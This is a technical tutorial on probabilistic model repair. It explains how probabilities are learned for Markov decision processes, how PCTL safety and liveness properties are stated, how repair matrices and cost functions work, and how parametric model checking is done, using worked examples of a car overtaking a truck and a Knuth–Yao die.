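# Repairing a learned Markov decision process to satisfy PCTL safety and liveness properties

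## Learned Markov decision processes, PCTL properties and the idea of repair

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of a system that moves from state to state, partly by choice and partly by chance. Engineers use MDPs to model systems such as car controllers and wireless protocols. They rarely know the probabilities exactly, so they often use a learning procedure to estimate them from recorded runs of the system. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the learned model meets a safety requirement. For example, the model may put the chance of a collision at 5% when the limit is 3%.

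Probabilistic model checking detects such violations by computing automatically whether a model satisfies a requirement. If the model does not, model repair searches for the smallest permitted change to its probabilities that makes the requirement hold. To understand such a change, one needs to know the model, how its probabilities are learned from data, and the logic that expresses the requirements.

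### States, actions and policies

The simplest model is a Markov chain. It has a finite set of states, an initial state and, for every pair of states s and s′, a fixed probability P(s, s′) of moving from s to s′ in one step. The probabilities out of each state sum to 1, and they depend only on that state, not on how the system reached it. Each state also has labels, such as "collision" or "reduced speed", which requirements refer to.

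An MDP adds actions, and each action available in a state has its own distribution over next states, written P(s, a, s′). *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) uses a definition in which the probabilities for a given state and action sum to 1 if the action is available there and to 0 otherwise. A Markov chain is an MDP with exactly one action in every state.

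In a made-up example, a car is stuck behind a slow truck. The model has three states: behind, clear and collision. While behind, the car can either follow or overtake. The other two states end the run, so the model never leaves them.

This MDP does not yet have a probability of collision, because nothing in it settles whether the car follows or overtakes. A policy settles that. It is a rule that chooses the action in each state, and the verification literature also calls it a scheduler or a strategy. In general a policy may look at the whole history and may choose at random. For simple questions, such as the largest or smallest chance of ever reaching some state, it is enough to consider policies that fix one action per state once and for all, as Pranger (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a set of lecture slides, points out. Fixing the action π(s) in every state turns the MDP into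 an ordinary Markov chain with

P_π(s, s′) = P(s, π(s), s′).

This is the Markov chain that the policy induces. The truck example has two such chains, one for always following and one for always overtaking.

### Learning the probabilities by counting

Suppose a log of test drives records 300 steps that began behind the truck.

| Action while behind | Still behind | Clear | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
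| Follow | 160 | 39 | 1 | 200 |
| Overtake | 20 | 76 | 4 | 100 |

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the probabilities under which the recorded data would have been most probable. Write N(s, a, s′) for the number of times that action a in state s led to s′, and N(s, a) for the number of times that a occurred in s at all. The probability of the whole log is a product with one factor P(s, a, s′) for each recorded step, so its logarithm is the sum of N(s, a, s′) · log P(s, a, s′). Maximising this sum, with the constraint that the probabilities for each state and action add up to 1, makes each probability proportional to its count:

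P(s, a, s′) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a).

So learning consists of counting and dividing. For following, the estimated probabilities of behind, clear and collision are 0.8, 0.195 and 0.005. For overtaking, they are 0.2, 0.76 and 0.04.

Work on repairing learned models uses the same estimator. *Trusted Machine Learning for Probabilistic Models* (Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues, 2016) applies it to simulated car traces to learn a Markov chain of a lane-change controller. *Model, Data and Reward Repair* (Ghosh, Jha and colleagues, 2018) applies it to message logs from a wireless sensor network to learn an MDP.

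Counting gives poor estimates for rare events, and safety requirements are usually about rare events. The estimate of 0.005 above rests on a single collision. Without that collision, the estimate would be zero, and a collision while following would be impossible in the model. *On Learning Markov Chains* (2018) describes the problem for independent draws: if an outcome is so improbable that it is unlikely to appear in the sample, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far an estimated distribution is from the true one, is infinite with high probability.

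The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every count. For a Markov chain with d states, *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (2015) uses (N(s, s′) + α) / (N(s) + dα) with α = 1/d, so that no estimated probability is zero. For an MDP, one does the same for each state and action separately. With three states and no collisions in 200 steps of following, the smoothed estimate of the collision probability would be (1/3)/201, or about 0.0017. However, smoothing also gives physically impossible transitions a positive probability. The choice of whether to smooth affects repair, because the standard formulation changes only probabilities that are already above zero and so cannot add a transition that the learning step missed.

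### Bounds in PCTL

Requirements on these models need a precise language, and the common choice is probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. It has formulas about states and formulas about paths, where a path is one infinite run of the model. A state formula can be a label, or a combination of other state formulas by "not" and "and". Path formulas describe how a run unfolds:

- X Φ ("next"): Φ holds in the state after the current one.
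- Φ₁ U Φ₂ ("until"): the run reaches a state where Φ₂ holds, and Φ₁ holds in every state before that.
- Φ₁ U≤n Φ₂ ("bounded until"): the same, within n steps.
- F Φ ("eventually"): the run reaches a state where Φ holds. It is shorthand for "true U Φ", and F≤n Φ is the version with a deadline.

The probability operator links the two levels. Pr≤p(φ) holds in a state if the runs from that state that satisfy φ have total probability at most p, and there are versions with <, ≥ and >. Pr≤p(φ) is itself a state formula, so it can appear inside larger ones. For example, Pranger gives a requirement on a communication protocol that is equivalent to saying that if the probability of losing the message completely within two steps is at least 0.1, then the probability of ever delivering it is below 0.9.

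Many requirements concern an amount, such as time or energy, that builds up over a run. These requirements use rewards, non-negative numbers attached to states, actions or transitions, which can also represent costs. The formula R≤m(F Φ) requires the expected total reward accumulated until the run reaches a Φ-state to be at most m. *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026) counts this expected reward among the standard queries of probabilistic model checking. If each step has a reward of 1, the formula bounds the expected number of steps.

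On a Markov chain, each of these quantities is a single number. Let x be the probability that a car that always follows ever collides. At each step behind the truck, the car collides with probability 0.005 or stays behind the truck with probability 0.8 and faces the same chance again, so x = 0.005 + 0.8x, which gives x = 0.025. The same reasoning gives the rest of this table.

| Starting behind the truck | Always follow | Always overtake |
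|---|---|---|
| Probability of ever colliding | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Probability of being clear within two steps | 0.351 | 0.912 |
| Expected steps until clear or collision | 5 | 1.25 |

*Model Repair for Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Hahn and colleagues, 2013) uses the standard definition, under which an MDP with no fixed policy satisfies a bound if the bound holds for every policy. An upper bound is therefore checked against the maximum probability over all policies, and a lower bound against the minimum. The truck model violates Pr≤0.03(F collision) because the maximum is 0.05, even though a car that always follows would stay within the limit. It also violates Pr≥0.9(F≤2 clear) because the minimum is 0.351, although overtaking would satisfy this bound.

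The minimum and maximum probabilities are easy to confuse. The introduction to the paper by Chen and colleagues gives an example of a PCTL property in which the minimum probability of reaching an unsafe state is below 0.01, but under the definition a page later, an upper bound applies to the maximum. A low minimum shows only that some policy is nearly safe. Pranger's slides give the worst-case version, in which a maximum probability of at most ε of reaching a bad state means that every policy avoids the bad state with probability at least 1 − ε.

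Negation also works differently on an MDP. A Markov chain must satisfy either Pr≤0.03(F collision) or Pr>0.03(F collision), but the truck MDP satisfies neither, because overtaking breaks the upper bound and following breaks the lower one. Fixing the policy removes this difficulty, because the requirement then applies only to the induced chain.

### Safety and liveness

Verification distinguishes safety properties from liveness properties, a distinction that goes back to Leslie Lamport's work in 1977. A safety property holds if something bad never happens, and a liveness property holds if something good eventually happens. In the working definition for probabilistic models, a safety property puts an upper bound on the probability of reaching a bad state, while a liveness property puts a lower bound on the probability of eventually reaching a good one. For example, Pr≤0.03(F collision) is a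 safety property and Pr≥0.9(F clear) is a liveness property.

Katoen, Song and Zhang (2014) made the distinction exact for Markov chains in *Probably Safe or Live*. They unfold a chain into the tree of all its possible runs, with probabilities on the branches, and cut the tree off at some finite depth. A property is a safety property if every violation already appears in such a finite tree and no continuation can undo it. It is a liveness property if every finite tree has some continuation that satisfies the property. The collision bound is a safety property because, if the chance of colliding is above 3%, some finite set of finite runs already has a total probability above 3%, and no continuation can lower it. "Eventually clear" is a liveness property because any finite tree can be continued so that every branch reaches a clear road.

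Katoen and colleagues show that, under the exact definition, Pr≤0.5(a U b) is a safety property but Pr<0.5(a U b) is not. A chain can reach a probability of exactly 0.5 only in the limit, in which case it violates the strict bound but no finite part of it is enough to establish the violation. The strict version is not a liveness property either, because a chain that starts in a b-state already violates it.

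Deadlines affect the classification even more. By the same definition, Pr≥0.9(F≤2 clear) is a safety property despite its lower bound, because the first two steps determine whether it holds and any violation can be detected at depth two.

Papers on repair are looser with these labels. Both papers by Ghosh and colleagues require a car that comes up behind a slow vehicle to satisfy

Pr>0.99(F (changedLane or reducedSpeed)),

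and both call this a safety property. Its purpose is certainly safety. Its form, though, is that of liveness: it is a lower bound on the probability of eventually reaching a good state. In fact the 2018 paper's own example of liveness, a car that should eventually cross a four-way intersection, has the same form. A car that tailgates for a thousand steps and only then slows down does nothing to violate the formula. Ghosh and colleagues do remark that a real controller would use versions with a time bound, and with a deadline added the formula would earn the name. For the purposes of repair the form is what counts, since it fixes the direction of the inequality and, on an MDP, whether the maximum or the minimum over policies has to satisfy it.

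### What it means to repair a model

The truck model can be made to satisfy the requirement Pr≤0.03(F collision) by lowering the collision probability of a single overtaking attempt from 0.04 to 0.024 and raising the probability of getting clear from 0.76 to 0.776, so that the total is still 1. A car that always overtakes then collides with probability 0.024/0.8 = 0.03, and no other policy has a higher collision probability, so the requirement holds. This change is a repair. Another repair lowers the collision probability only to 0.027 but also lowers the chance of still being behind the truck from 0.2 to 0.1. Choosing between repairs requires a cost function and a decision about which probabilities may change.

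Researchers studied repair for non-probabilistic systems before probabilistic ones. Buccafurri, Eiter and colleagues (1999), in *Enhancing Model Checking in Verification by AI Techniques*, observed that model checking could test a concurrent system against its specification but could not pinpoint the error or suggest a correction. They introduced a "system repair problem" for non-probabilistic programs and protocols. Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues (2011), in *Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems*, extended repair to Markov chains. They treated the changes to the probabilities as unknowns, computed the probability of the property as a function of those unknowns, and passed the result to a numerical optimiser. Chen and colleagues extended the problem to MDPs in 2013, where a single such function need not exist, and settled for approximate solutions. All of this work repairs hand-written models.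 Ghosh and colleagues applied repair to models learned from data, starting with Markov chains in 2016. They named MDPs as future work and took them up in 2018.

Learning a model raises the question of what its probabilities represent, which is easy to skip when an engineer designed the model. Sometimes the learned model is a controller. In the lane-change chain of 2016, the states include moving to the left lane, moving to the right lane and staying in the current lane at reduced speed, and the transition probabilities describe how the controller chooses among them. Whoever owns the controller can change how the car behaves by replacing those probabilities. Bartocci and colleagues have this kind of situation in mind when they describe the matrix of changes as a strategy for controlling the chain and relate repair to the design of controllers for linear systems.

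In other cases the model describes the environment. The 0.04 in the truck example summarises other drivers, wet roads and bad luck. We can estimate that number, but changing it to 0.024 in the model does not change the road or the other drivers. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022), a survey of models with unknown probabilities, mentions component fault rates and packet loss as quantities that are at best partially known. At design time, however, an engineer who has yet to choose a component can treat its failure rate as something to decide, within the range of what suppliers sell.

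Many learned models mix the two. If a controller picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the log of its behaviour yields a Markov chain whose entries are

P_π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′).

Counting transitions from s to s′ estimates the whole sum, but the controller sets only the factor π(a | s). If the log also records the actions, one can estimate the factors separately and restrict the repair to π. Changing π alone is enough in the truck example, where a car that overtakes with probability at most 1/17 at each step, and otherwise follows, has at most a 3% chance of ever colliding.

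## Choosing which probabilities may change and what a change costs

The modeller uses a repair matrix to specify which probabilities a repair may change. A cost function then ranks the repairs that the matrix allows.

### The repair matrix

The transition probabilities of a Markov chain form a matrix P, with a row for each state and a column for each possible successor. Bartocci and colleagues add to it a matrix of the same size, the repair matrix Z. Each entry of Z is a linear combination of repair parameters v₁, …, vᵣ, which are unknown numbers, and the entries that the repair may not touch are zero. The repaired chain has the matrix

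P′ = P + Z.

The problem is to find the parameter values with the lowest cost g(v) that meet these conditions:

- Each row of Z sums to zero, so each row of P′ still sums to 1.
- The repaired chain satisfies the PCTL property.
- P′(s, t) is zero exactly when P(s, t) is zero, so no transition appears or disappears.

The last of these is the fixed-graph condition. A model's graph has an arrow for every transition with positive probability, and the repair must keep every arrow. The optimiser must therefore hold each probability it changes strictly between 0 and 1.

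In an MDP, each action available in a state has its own row of probabilities, so Chen and colleagues give Z an entry Z(s, a, s′) for each state, action and successor. The entries in each row of Z sum to zero. For example, the simpler truck repair sets Z(behind, overtake, collision) = −v and Z(behind, overtake, clear) = v, with v = 0.016. Chen and colleagues also allow a second matrix that changes the rewards.

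Ghosh and colleagues instead write Z as an n by n matrix for an MDP with n states. This matrix has only one entry for the step from "behind" to "collision", but the truck model has two probabilities for that step, 0.005 when following and 0.04 when overtaking. Subtracting 0.016 from both would make the first one negative. The n by n matrix is enough once a policy has turned the MDP into a Markov chain, but until then Z needs the extra index for the action.

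### Controllable states, shared parameters and bounds

A state is controllable if its row of Z has at least one non-zero entry. Controllable states have to be chosen from knowledge of the real system, because the mathematics doesn't determine them. In a case study by Bartocci and colleagues, an intruder uses the Kaminsky attack to plant a false address in the memory of a domain name server. The server's owner can widen the range of port numbers that the intruder has to guess. The popularity of the requested names also affects the attack, but the repair doesn't change it because the owner can't control it.

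Several entries of Z can share a parameter, which makes sense when one physical change affects many transitions. For example, Ghosh and colleagues repair a network of nine sensor nodes with two parameters, one for each group of nodes.

Sharing a parameter among several transitions restricts the repair, as in an example from Bartocci and colleagues. Knuth and Yao's procedure simulates a fair die by tossing a fair coin three or more times, and the repair must lower the chance of rolling a 1 from 1/6 to at most 1/8. The shortest way to roll a 1 is heads, heads, tails, while heads on the third toss sends the procedure back to the second. With a single parameter, the same biased coin is used for every toss, and solving the constraint gives a probability of heads of about 0.42. With three parameters, each of the three tosses has its own coin. If all three cost the same to change, the minimum-cost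 repair sets the probabilities of heads to about 0.46, 0.44 and 0.53. The third probability rises while the other two fall, which a single shared parameter doesn't allow.

The modeller can also bound each change, which Ghosh and colleagues suggest as a way to consider only small perturbations. Even without such bounds, the probabilities in a row limit each other. Chen and colleagues give the example of a row with the entries 0.3 + x₁, 0.3 + x₂ and 0.4 − x₁ − x₂. Since no entry may be negative, the permitted pairs (x₁, x₂) form a triangle. An algorithm that searches a box of parameter values must separately check whether each point gives a valid model.

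### What each cost function favours

The usual cost is a weighted sum of squares,

g(v) = w₁v₁² + … + wᵣvᵣ²,

with positive weights. Doubling a change quadruples its cost, so this function prefers several small changes to one large one. The weights say which parameters are harder to change. In the die example, Bartocci and colleagues also consider weights of 10, 5 and 1 for the three coins. The cheapest probabilities of heads then become about 0.49, 0.47 and 0.61, so most of the change falls on the third coin.

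Chatzieleftheriou and Katsaros (2018), in *Abstract Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems*, use the sum of the absolute changes in all transition probabilities instead. Within a row this is twice the amount of probability that the repair moves from some successors to others. Two further candidates are the size of the largest change and a statistical divergence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the repaired rows from the original ones is

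D = Σ P′(s, t) · log(P′(s, t) / P(s, t)),

where the sum runs over all transitions.

A made-up example shows how differently these functions behave. A network sends two thirds of its messages over route A, which loses 6% of them, and the rest over route B, which loses 24%. The overall loss rate is 12%, and the requirement is at most 9%. The repair may lower the loss rate on either route but not change how the network divides the messages. If the loss rates on A and B fall by v_A and v_B, the requirement becomes 2v_A + v_B ≥ 0.09.

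| Cost function | Loss on A after repair | Loss on B after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares, equal weights | 0.024 | 0.222 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 0.015 | 0.240 |
| Largest change | 0.030 | 0.210 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.037 | 0.196 |

Minimising the sum of squared changes makes each change proportional to how much it helps, so route A, which carries twice the traffic, changes twice as much as route B. Minimising the sum of absolute changes alters only route A, which is useful if the modeller wants to change as few probabilities as possible. Minimising the largest change makes both changes equal, since keeping one smaller than the other would not reduce the largest change.

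The divergence puts more of the change on route B. In a row with two outcomes, moving a probability p by a small δ adds roughly δ²/(2p(1 − p)) to the divergence, about three times as much for A as for B. The divergence is in effect a sum of squares whose weights depend on the original probabilities, and it discourages large relative changes to the probabilities of rare events. It is infinite if the repair gives a positive probability to a transition that had none. Weighting each row by its number of observations would measure the cost against the training data.

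Ghosh and colleagues describe the sum of squares as the Frobenius norm of Z. That norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and taking the root doesn't change which repair has the lowest cost. But summing over the entries of Z is not the same as summing over the parameters. The sum over parameters counts a change to the shared coin once, however many tosses it affects. The cost is therefore about 0.0062, nearly the same as the 0.0058 for three separate coins, although the shared coin shifts every toss by almost 0.08.

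The truck model has the same problem. Suppose that x lowers the chance of a collision while overtaking, y lowers the chance of staying behind, and "clear" receives x + y. If the cost is x² + y², nearly all the probability taken from "collision" goes to "clear", because the cost doesn't count changes to that entry. If the cost includes all three entries, the lowest-cost repair divides that probability almost evenly between "clear" and "behind". So the cost depends on how the modeller parameterizes the changes, which seems undesirable.

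The sum of absolute changes is also a proper distance, as Chatzieleftheriou and Katsaros show, so the total cost of two successive repairs is never less than the cost of going directly to the same result. The sum of squares lacks this property. For example, two steps of 0.01 have a total cost of 0.0002, while a single step of 0.02 has a cost of 0.0004. However, the sum of squares is smooth everywhere, and Bartocci and colleagues require a differentiable cost. The absolute value has a kink at zero, which is awkward for gradient-based optimisers but is also why many changes stay at exactly zero.

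The cost of a change sometimes depends little on its size. For example, replacing a component may cost the same whether its failure rate falls by a tenth or by half. *Model Repair Revamped* (Češka, Dehnert and colleagues, 2019) chooses from a finite set of possible repairs and assigns each a whole-number cost, so a modeller can also set a budget.

Bartocci and colleagues have a variant that maximises the expected reward minus the cost of the repair. They apply it to Zeroconf, a protocol by which a new device picks its own network address. If the chance that the address is already in use falls from 0.6 to about 0.5, the expected number of steps falls from 6.15 to 5.1. Subtracting the cost from the reward only makes sense if the modeller can express steps and changes of probability in the same unit.

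### How close the repaired model stays to the original

A small change to the matrix can cause a large change in behaviour. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and move to bisimilar states with the same probabilities. ε-bisimilarity allows an error of up to ε in each step. Bartocci and colleagues state that the original and repaired chains are ε-bisimilar, where ε is the largest value in Z. Ghosh and colleagues make the same claim for MDPs and add that any path probability in the repaired model is within ε of the corresponding one in the original.

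A small change in transition probabilities can cause a much larger change in the probability of reaching a goal. Suppose a state loops back to itself with probability 0.98 and moves to "goal" and to "failure" with probability 0.01 each. The probability x of eventually reaching the goal satisfies x = 0.01 + 0.98x, so x = 0.5. If a repair moves 0.005 from failure to goal, the equation becomes x = 0.015 + 0.98x, so x = 0.75. The largest change in the transition matrix is 0.005, but the probability of reaching the goal rises by 0.25, fifty times as much.

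In this example, the probability of each path changes by at most ε. The path that loops n times and then reaches the goal changes in probability by 0.98ⁿ · 0.005, which is never more than 0.005. But a PCTL formula depends on the total probability of all the paths that satisfy it, and here that total changes by 0.005/0.02 = 0.25. The probability of a single path can also change by more than ε. If a repair lowers the probability of each step in a ten-step path from 0.99 to 0.98, the probability of the path falls from 0.904 to 0.817.

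The claim of ε-bisimilarity also needs some care. Bartocci and colleagues prove it in one sentence, which relies on a definition from 1990. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known definition today, which concerns sets of successors. If s and t are ε-bisimilar, then for every set A of states, the probability that t moves to a state related to one in A is at least the probability that s moves into A, minus ε.

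Suppose a row has four successors with different labels, and the repair adds 0.01 to the probabilities of two of them and subtracts 0.01 from the other two. No entry changes by more than 0.01, but the probability of landing in the first pair rises by 0.02. The safe value for ε is therefore the largest amount of probability the repair moves within any one row. The amount moved in a row is half the sum of the absolute changes in its entries. For rows with up to three successors, this amount equals the largest absolute change.

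With ε defined this way, some versions of the gloss are correct. For properties that depend on only the first k steps, Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove that the probabilities differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is at most kε. In the looping example, the chance of reaching the goal within ten steps rises from 0.091 to 0.137, a difference of 0.046, and the bound is 0.049. Bian and Abate also show that no smaller bound holds in general. But under a looser definition that also appears in the literature, reachability probabilities can differ by almost 1 within two steps, however small ε is.

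Without a deadline, k has no limit and this bound is useless. Spork and colleagues give another, which comes from work in control theory:

|change in the probability of reaching the goal| ≤ ε · E(N).

Here N is the number of steps until the run reaches the goal or a state from which the goal is unreachable. The bound assumes that the labels mark the states that cannot reach the goal. In the looping example, E(N) is 1/0.02 = 50, and 0.005 · 50 is exactly the 0.25 found above. Spork and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that the bound is tight.

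The bound is much smaller for the truck model. A car that always overtakes needs 1.25 steps on average, so moving 0.016 from "collision" to "clear" can change the collision probability by at most 0.02. The actual change, from 0.05 to 0.03, equals this bound. A car that always follows needs 5 steps, so a change of the same size could have four times the effect. In an MDP, ε alone is therefore a poor measure of a repair's effect, because the policy determines how long the run lasts. The cost functions above account for this only if the modeller builds it into the weights.

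### Keeping the transition graph fixed

Under the fixed-graph condition, a repair can bring the probability of a collision arbitrarily close to zero but can't remove the possibility, so no repair satisfies Pr≤0(F collision). If a state had only one successor in the data, that transition has probability 1 and the repair can't change it. Češka and colleagues therefore remark that the original notion of model repair is "transition probability repair". The definition by Chatzieleftheriou and Katsaros does not include the condition, and other methods deliberately add or delete transitions.

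Because the restriction keeps the graph fixed, it prevents sudden jumps in the probability of reaching a goal. For example, a state that loops with probability 0.999 and moves to the goal with probability 0.001 eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. Deleting the second transition changes the matrix by only 0.001, but the probability of reaching the goal drops from 1 to 0. As long as the transition keeps any positive probability, however small, that probability stays at 1.

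The graph of a Markov chain determines which states can reach the goal and which reach it with certainty. If the graph is fixed, an algorithm can find these states once, before it knows the parameter values. Češka and colleagues report that this takes polynomial time on a parametric Markov chain, but that the problem becomes NP-complete, with no known efficient method, if parameters may delete transitions. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, find a related effect for equivalent states, which behave identically. If two states stay equivalent under every small change that adds no transition, they also stay equivalent under every large one.

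For the remaining states, the probabilities of reaching the goal solve a system of linear equations like the one for x above. If the loop probability could rise to 1, that equation would become x = x, which has no unique solution. The fixed-graph condition excludes this case, so the system has exactly one solution for every permitted choice of parameters, and a single formula in the parameters gives that solution.

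## Turning the temporal property into a constraint on the parameters

An ordinary probabilistic model checker computes the probability of a property as a number, while parametric model checking computes it as a function f of the repair parameters. To satisfy the property Pr≤b(φ), the repaired chain's parameter values v must satisfy f(v) ≤ b, and this inequality becomes a constraint for the optimiser. On a Markov chain, f is a rational function, which is one polynomial divided by another. An MDP has no single f, because each policy induces its own chain. With m actions and n states, there can be mⁿ policies even if each fixes one action per state (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020, *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*).

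### From a formula to a set of target states

For an until formula Φ₁ U Φ₂, the algorithm marks every state where Φ₂ holds as a target. It marks every state where neither Φ₁ nor Φ₂ holds as a dead end, because a run that enters one before reaching a target has violated the formula. The algorithm then removes the outgoing transitions from both. In the modified chain, a run satisfies the formula if and only if it reaches a target.

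The probability of X Φ is the sum of the first-step probabilities of moving to a Φ-state, so it is linear in the parameters. A requirement that something always holds becomes a bound on the probability that it ever fails. For example, a lower bound of 0.99 on the probability of always staying in lane is an upper bound of 0.01 on the probability of ever leaving it, because the two probabilities sum to 1. Jansen and colleagues note that the reduction also covers requirements on infinite runs, such as returning to a charging point infinitely often, if one first combines the chain with an automaton that tracks the requirement.

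A single search of the fixed graph then finds all states from which no target is reachable, and these become dead ends too.

This can shrink a model considerably. The Knuth–Yao die has 13 states, including the six outcomes. For the probability of rolling a 1, only three non-outcome states matter: the start, the state H after one head, and the state HH after two. The others don't matter because tails in the start state or in H makes a 1 impossible. Tails in HH gives a 1, and heads in HH leads back to H. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of heads in the start state, H and HH.

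### Linear equations with parametric coefficients

Let x_s be the probability of reaching a target from state s. It is 1 if s is a target and 0 if s is a dead end. In every other state,

x_s = Σ P′(s, t) · x_t,

where the sum runs over all successors t. These are the equations that an ordinary model checker solves, except that the coefficients P′(s, t) now contain parameters.

In the truck model, suppose that the car always overtakes. A repair lowers the chance of a collision by v and the chance of staying behind by w, and "clear" receives both amounts. The equation for the state "behind" is x = (0.04 − v) + (0.2 − w)x, so

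f(v, w) = (0.04 − v) / (0.8 + w).

The denominator is positive for all permitted values, so f ≤ 0.03 is equivalent to v + 0.03w ≥ 0.016. This inequality describes every repair of the overtaking car's model that these two parameters allow. Changing w alone can't repair the model. Because w must stay below 0.2, the term 0.03w is less than 0.006, so v must be greater than 0.01.

In larger chains too, Cramer's rule gives each x_s as one determinant divided by another, and both determinants are polynomials in the parameters if the coefficients are. In *Parametric Markov Chains*, Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein (2017) use this to show that if the transition probabilities are linear in the parameters, neither the numerator nor the denominator of f has a degree above the number of states.

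### Eliminating one state at a time

Instead of handling the equations as a matrix, most tools work on the graph. They remove the intermediate states one by one and adjust the remaining transitions so that the probability of reaching a target stays the same. To remove a state s, the algorithm takes every predecessor s₁ and every successor s₂ of s, leaving out s itself, and replaces

P(s₁, s₂) with P(s₁, s₂) + P(s₁, s) · P(s, s₂) / (1 − P(s, s)).

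The added term is the probability of going from s₁ to s₂ by way of s. A run may loop at s any number of times before it leaves. If the loop has probability q, summing over the number of loops gives the factor 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) in the rule. The fixed-graph condition keeps q below 1 in any state that can reach a target.

On the die, the algorithm can start with HH. Its only predecessor is H, and its successors are H and the outcome "one". Removing HH gives H a loop with probability p₂p₃ and a direct transition to "one" with probability p₂(1 − p₃). The algorithm then removes H, where the loop makes it divide by 1 − p₂p₃. One transition from the start to "one" remains, and its label is the function sought:

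f = p₁p₂(1 − p₃) / (1 − p₂p₃).

If the start state had acquired a loop along the way, a final division would remove it. If there are several targets, f is the sum of the labels that lead to them.

Eliminating a state means solving its equation for x_s and substituting the result into the other equations. Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, therefore see no fundamental advantage over Gaussian elimination. State elimination does skip some work, because it computes only the probability from the initial state and drops any state that becomes unreachable during elimination.

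### The die with one coin

If the same coin decides every toss, all three probabilities equal p, and

f(p) = p²(1 − p) / (1 − p²) = p² / (1 + p).

For a fair coin, the function gives (1/4)/(3/2) = 1/6, the correct probability for one face of a die. *Accelerated Model Checking of Parametric Markov Chains* (Gainer, Hahn and Schewe, 2018) gives (1 − x)²/(2 − x) for one face of the same die, which is this function with x = 1 − p.

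The last step above cancelled the factor 1 − p, which is allowed only when p is below 1. At p = 1 the simplified function has the value 1/2, but a coin that always lands heads sends the procedure back and forth between H and HH forever, so it never rolls a 1. The formula is correct only for parameter values that keep the probability of every transition in the graph above zero.

The requirement Pr≤1/8(F one) now becomes p²/(1 + p) ≤ 1/8. Multiplying out gives 8p² − p − 1 ≤ 0, which for positive p means

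p ≤ (1 + √33)/16 ≈ 0.42154.

The repair that changes the coin least sets p to exactly this value, which is irrational even though the model and the bound contain only simple fractions. A decimal approximation must be rounded down, since 0.4215 satisfies the requirement and 0.4216 violates it. With the strict bound Pr<1/8, there would be no smallest repair, because another permitted p would always be closer to the limit.

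### The die with three coins

Bartocci and colleagues write the three probabilities as 1/2 + v₁, 1/2 + v₂ and 1/2 + v₃. Their optimisation problem is to minimise the weighted sum of squares subject to −0.5 < vᵢ < 0.5 for each parameter and

(8v₁v₂v₃ − 4(v₁v₂ − v₂v₃ − v₁v₃) − 2(v₁ + v₂ − v₃) − 1) / (8v₂v₃ + 4v₂ + 4v₃ − 6) − 1/8 ≤ 0.

The long fraction is the f derived above, with its numerator and denominator both multiplied by −8. (The paper attaches the constraint to the strategy with a single coin, but its three parameters show that it belongs to the strategy with three.)

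Solvers often prefer polynomial constraints, and one gets rid of the fraction by multiplying with its denominator. Here that takes some care: the denominator is −6 when all parameters are 0, so multiplying by it reverses the inequality. Its sign can't change within the permitted range, because it would have to pass through zero, where the equations would have no unique solution. The permitted values form one connected piece, so checking the sign at a single point settles it everywhere. In terms of the probabilities of heads, the result is

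8p₁p₂(1 − p₃) ≤ 1 − p₂p₃.

The cheapest repair with equal weights makes the two sides equal, at about 0.765.

That repair lowers p₁ and p₂ but raises p₃ because f, the chance of a 1, increases with p₁ and p₂ and decreases with p₃. At the fair coin, its slopes in p₁, p₂ and p₃ are 1/3, 4/9 and −2/9. Raising p₃ lowers the chance of a 1 because more heads in HH means more returns to H, where the procedure can still end with a 2 or a 3. The repair changes the three probabilities by −0.042, −0.056 and +0.030, almost exactly in proportion to the slopes but with opposite signs.

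In larger models such effects are hard to guess, and increasing a parameter may help over one part of its range and harm over another. Gainer and colleagues computed f for a protocol that sends a file in pieces over unreliable channels. The property was that the sender reports a failure after more than eight pieces have arrived. Its probability first rises with channel reliability and then falls, because few transfers get past eight pieces on poor channels and few fail after that point on good ones.

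### Daws's regular expressions

Conrado Daws introduced an earlier version of this computation in 2004, and Bartocci and colleagues base their account on it. Daws treated the chain as a finite automaton, a machine that reads strings of letters, and the expressions on the transitions as its letters. Each path to a target spells a string, and a regular expression describes all of these strings at once. For the die it is

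p₁ (p₂ p₃)* p₂ (1 − p₃),

where the star means "repeat any number of times, including none". Four rules turn the expression into a function:

- A letter stands for the expression on its transition.
- A choice between two expressions becomes a sum.
- One expression followed by another becomes a product.
- A starred expression with value y becomes 1/(1 − y).

They give p₁ · 1/(1 − p₂p₃) · p₂(1 − p₃) for the die, which is the same f as before. The star corresponds to the loop factor in state elimination.

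The rules are correct only if every transition counts as a separate letter. Suppose the property is "roll a 2 or a 3" and the coin is fair. After heads and then tails, both results of the next toss reach a target, each with probability 1/2. If both transitions were labelled "1/2", the usual simplifications for regular expressions would reduce "1/2 or 1/2" to "1/2", because both describe the same set of strings, and the program would compute a probability of 1/2 instead of 1.

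A second drawback is that the expression can become very long before it is evaluated. Later tools, including PARAM, which Bartocci and colleagues used, therefore store rational functions on the transitions from the start and simplify them after each elimination.

### Deadlines and expected rewards

A deadline makes elimination unnecessary. For F≤n Φ, the algorithm starts with a vector that has a 1 for every target and a 0 for every other state. It multiplies this vector by the transition matrix n times, with the targets looping back to themselves. After k multiplications, the vector contains, for each state, the probability of reaching a target within k steps. The algorithm never divides, so f is a polynomial if the transition probabilities are. Junges and colleagues advise against copying the chain once for each time step and eliminating the copies, because this creates many states only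 to remove them.

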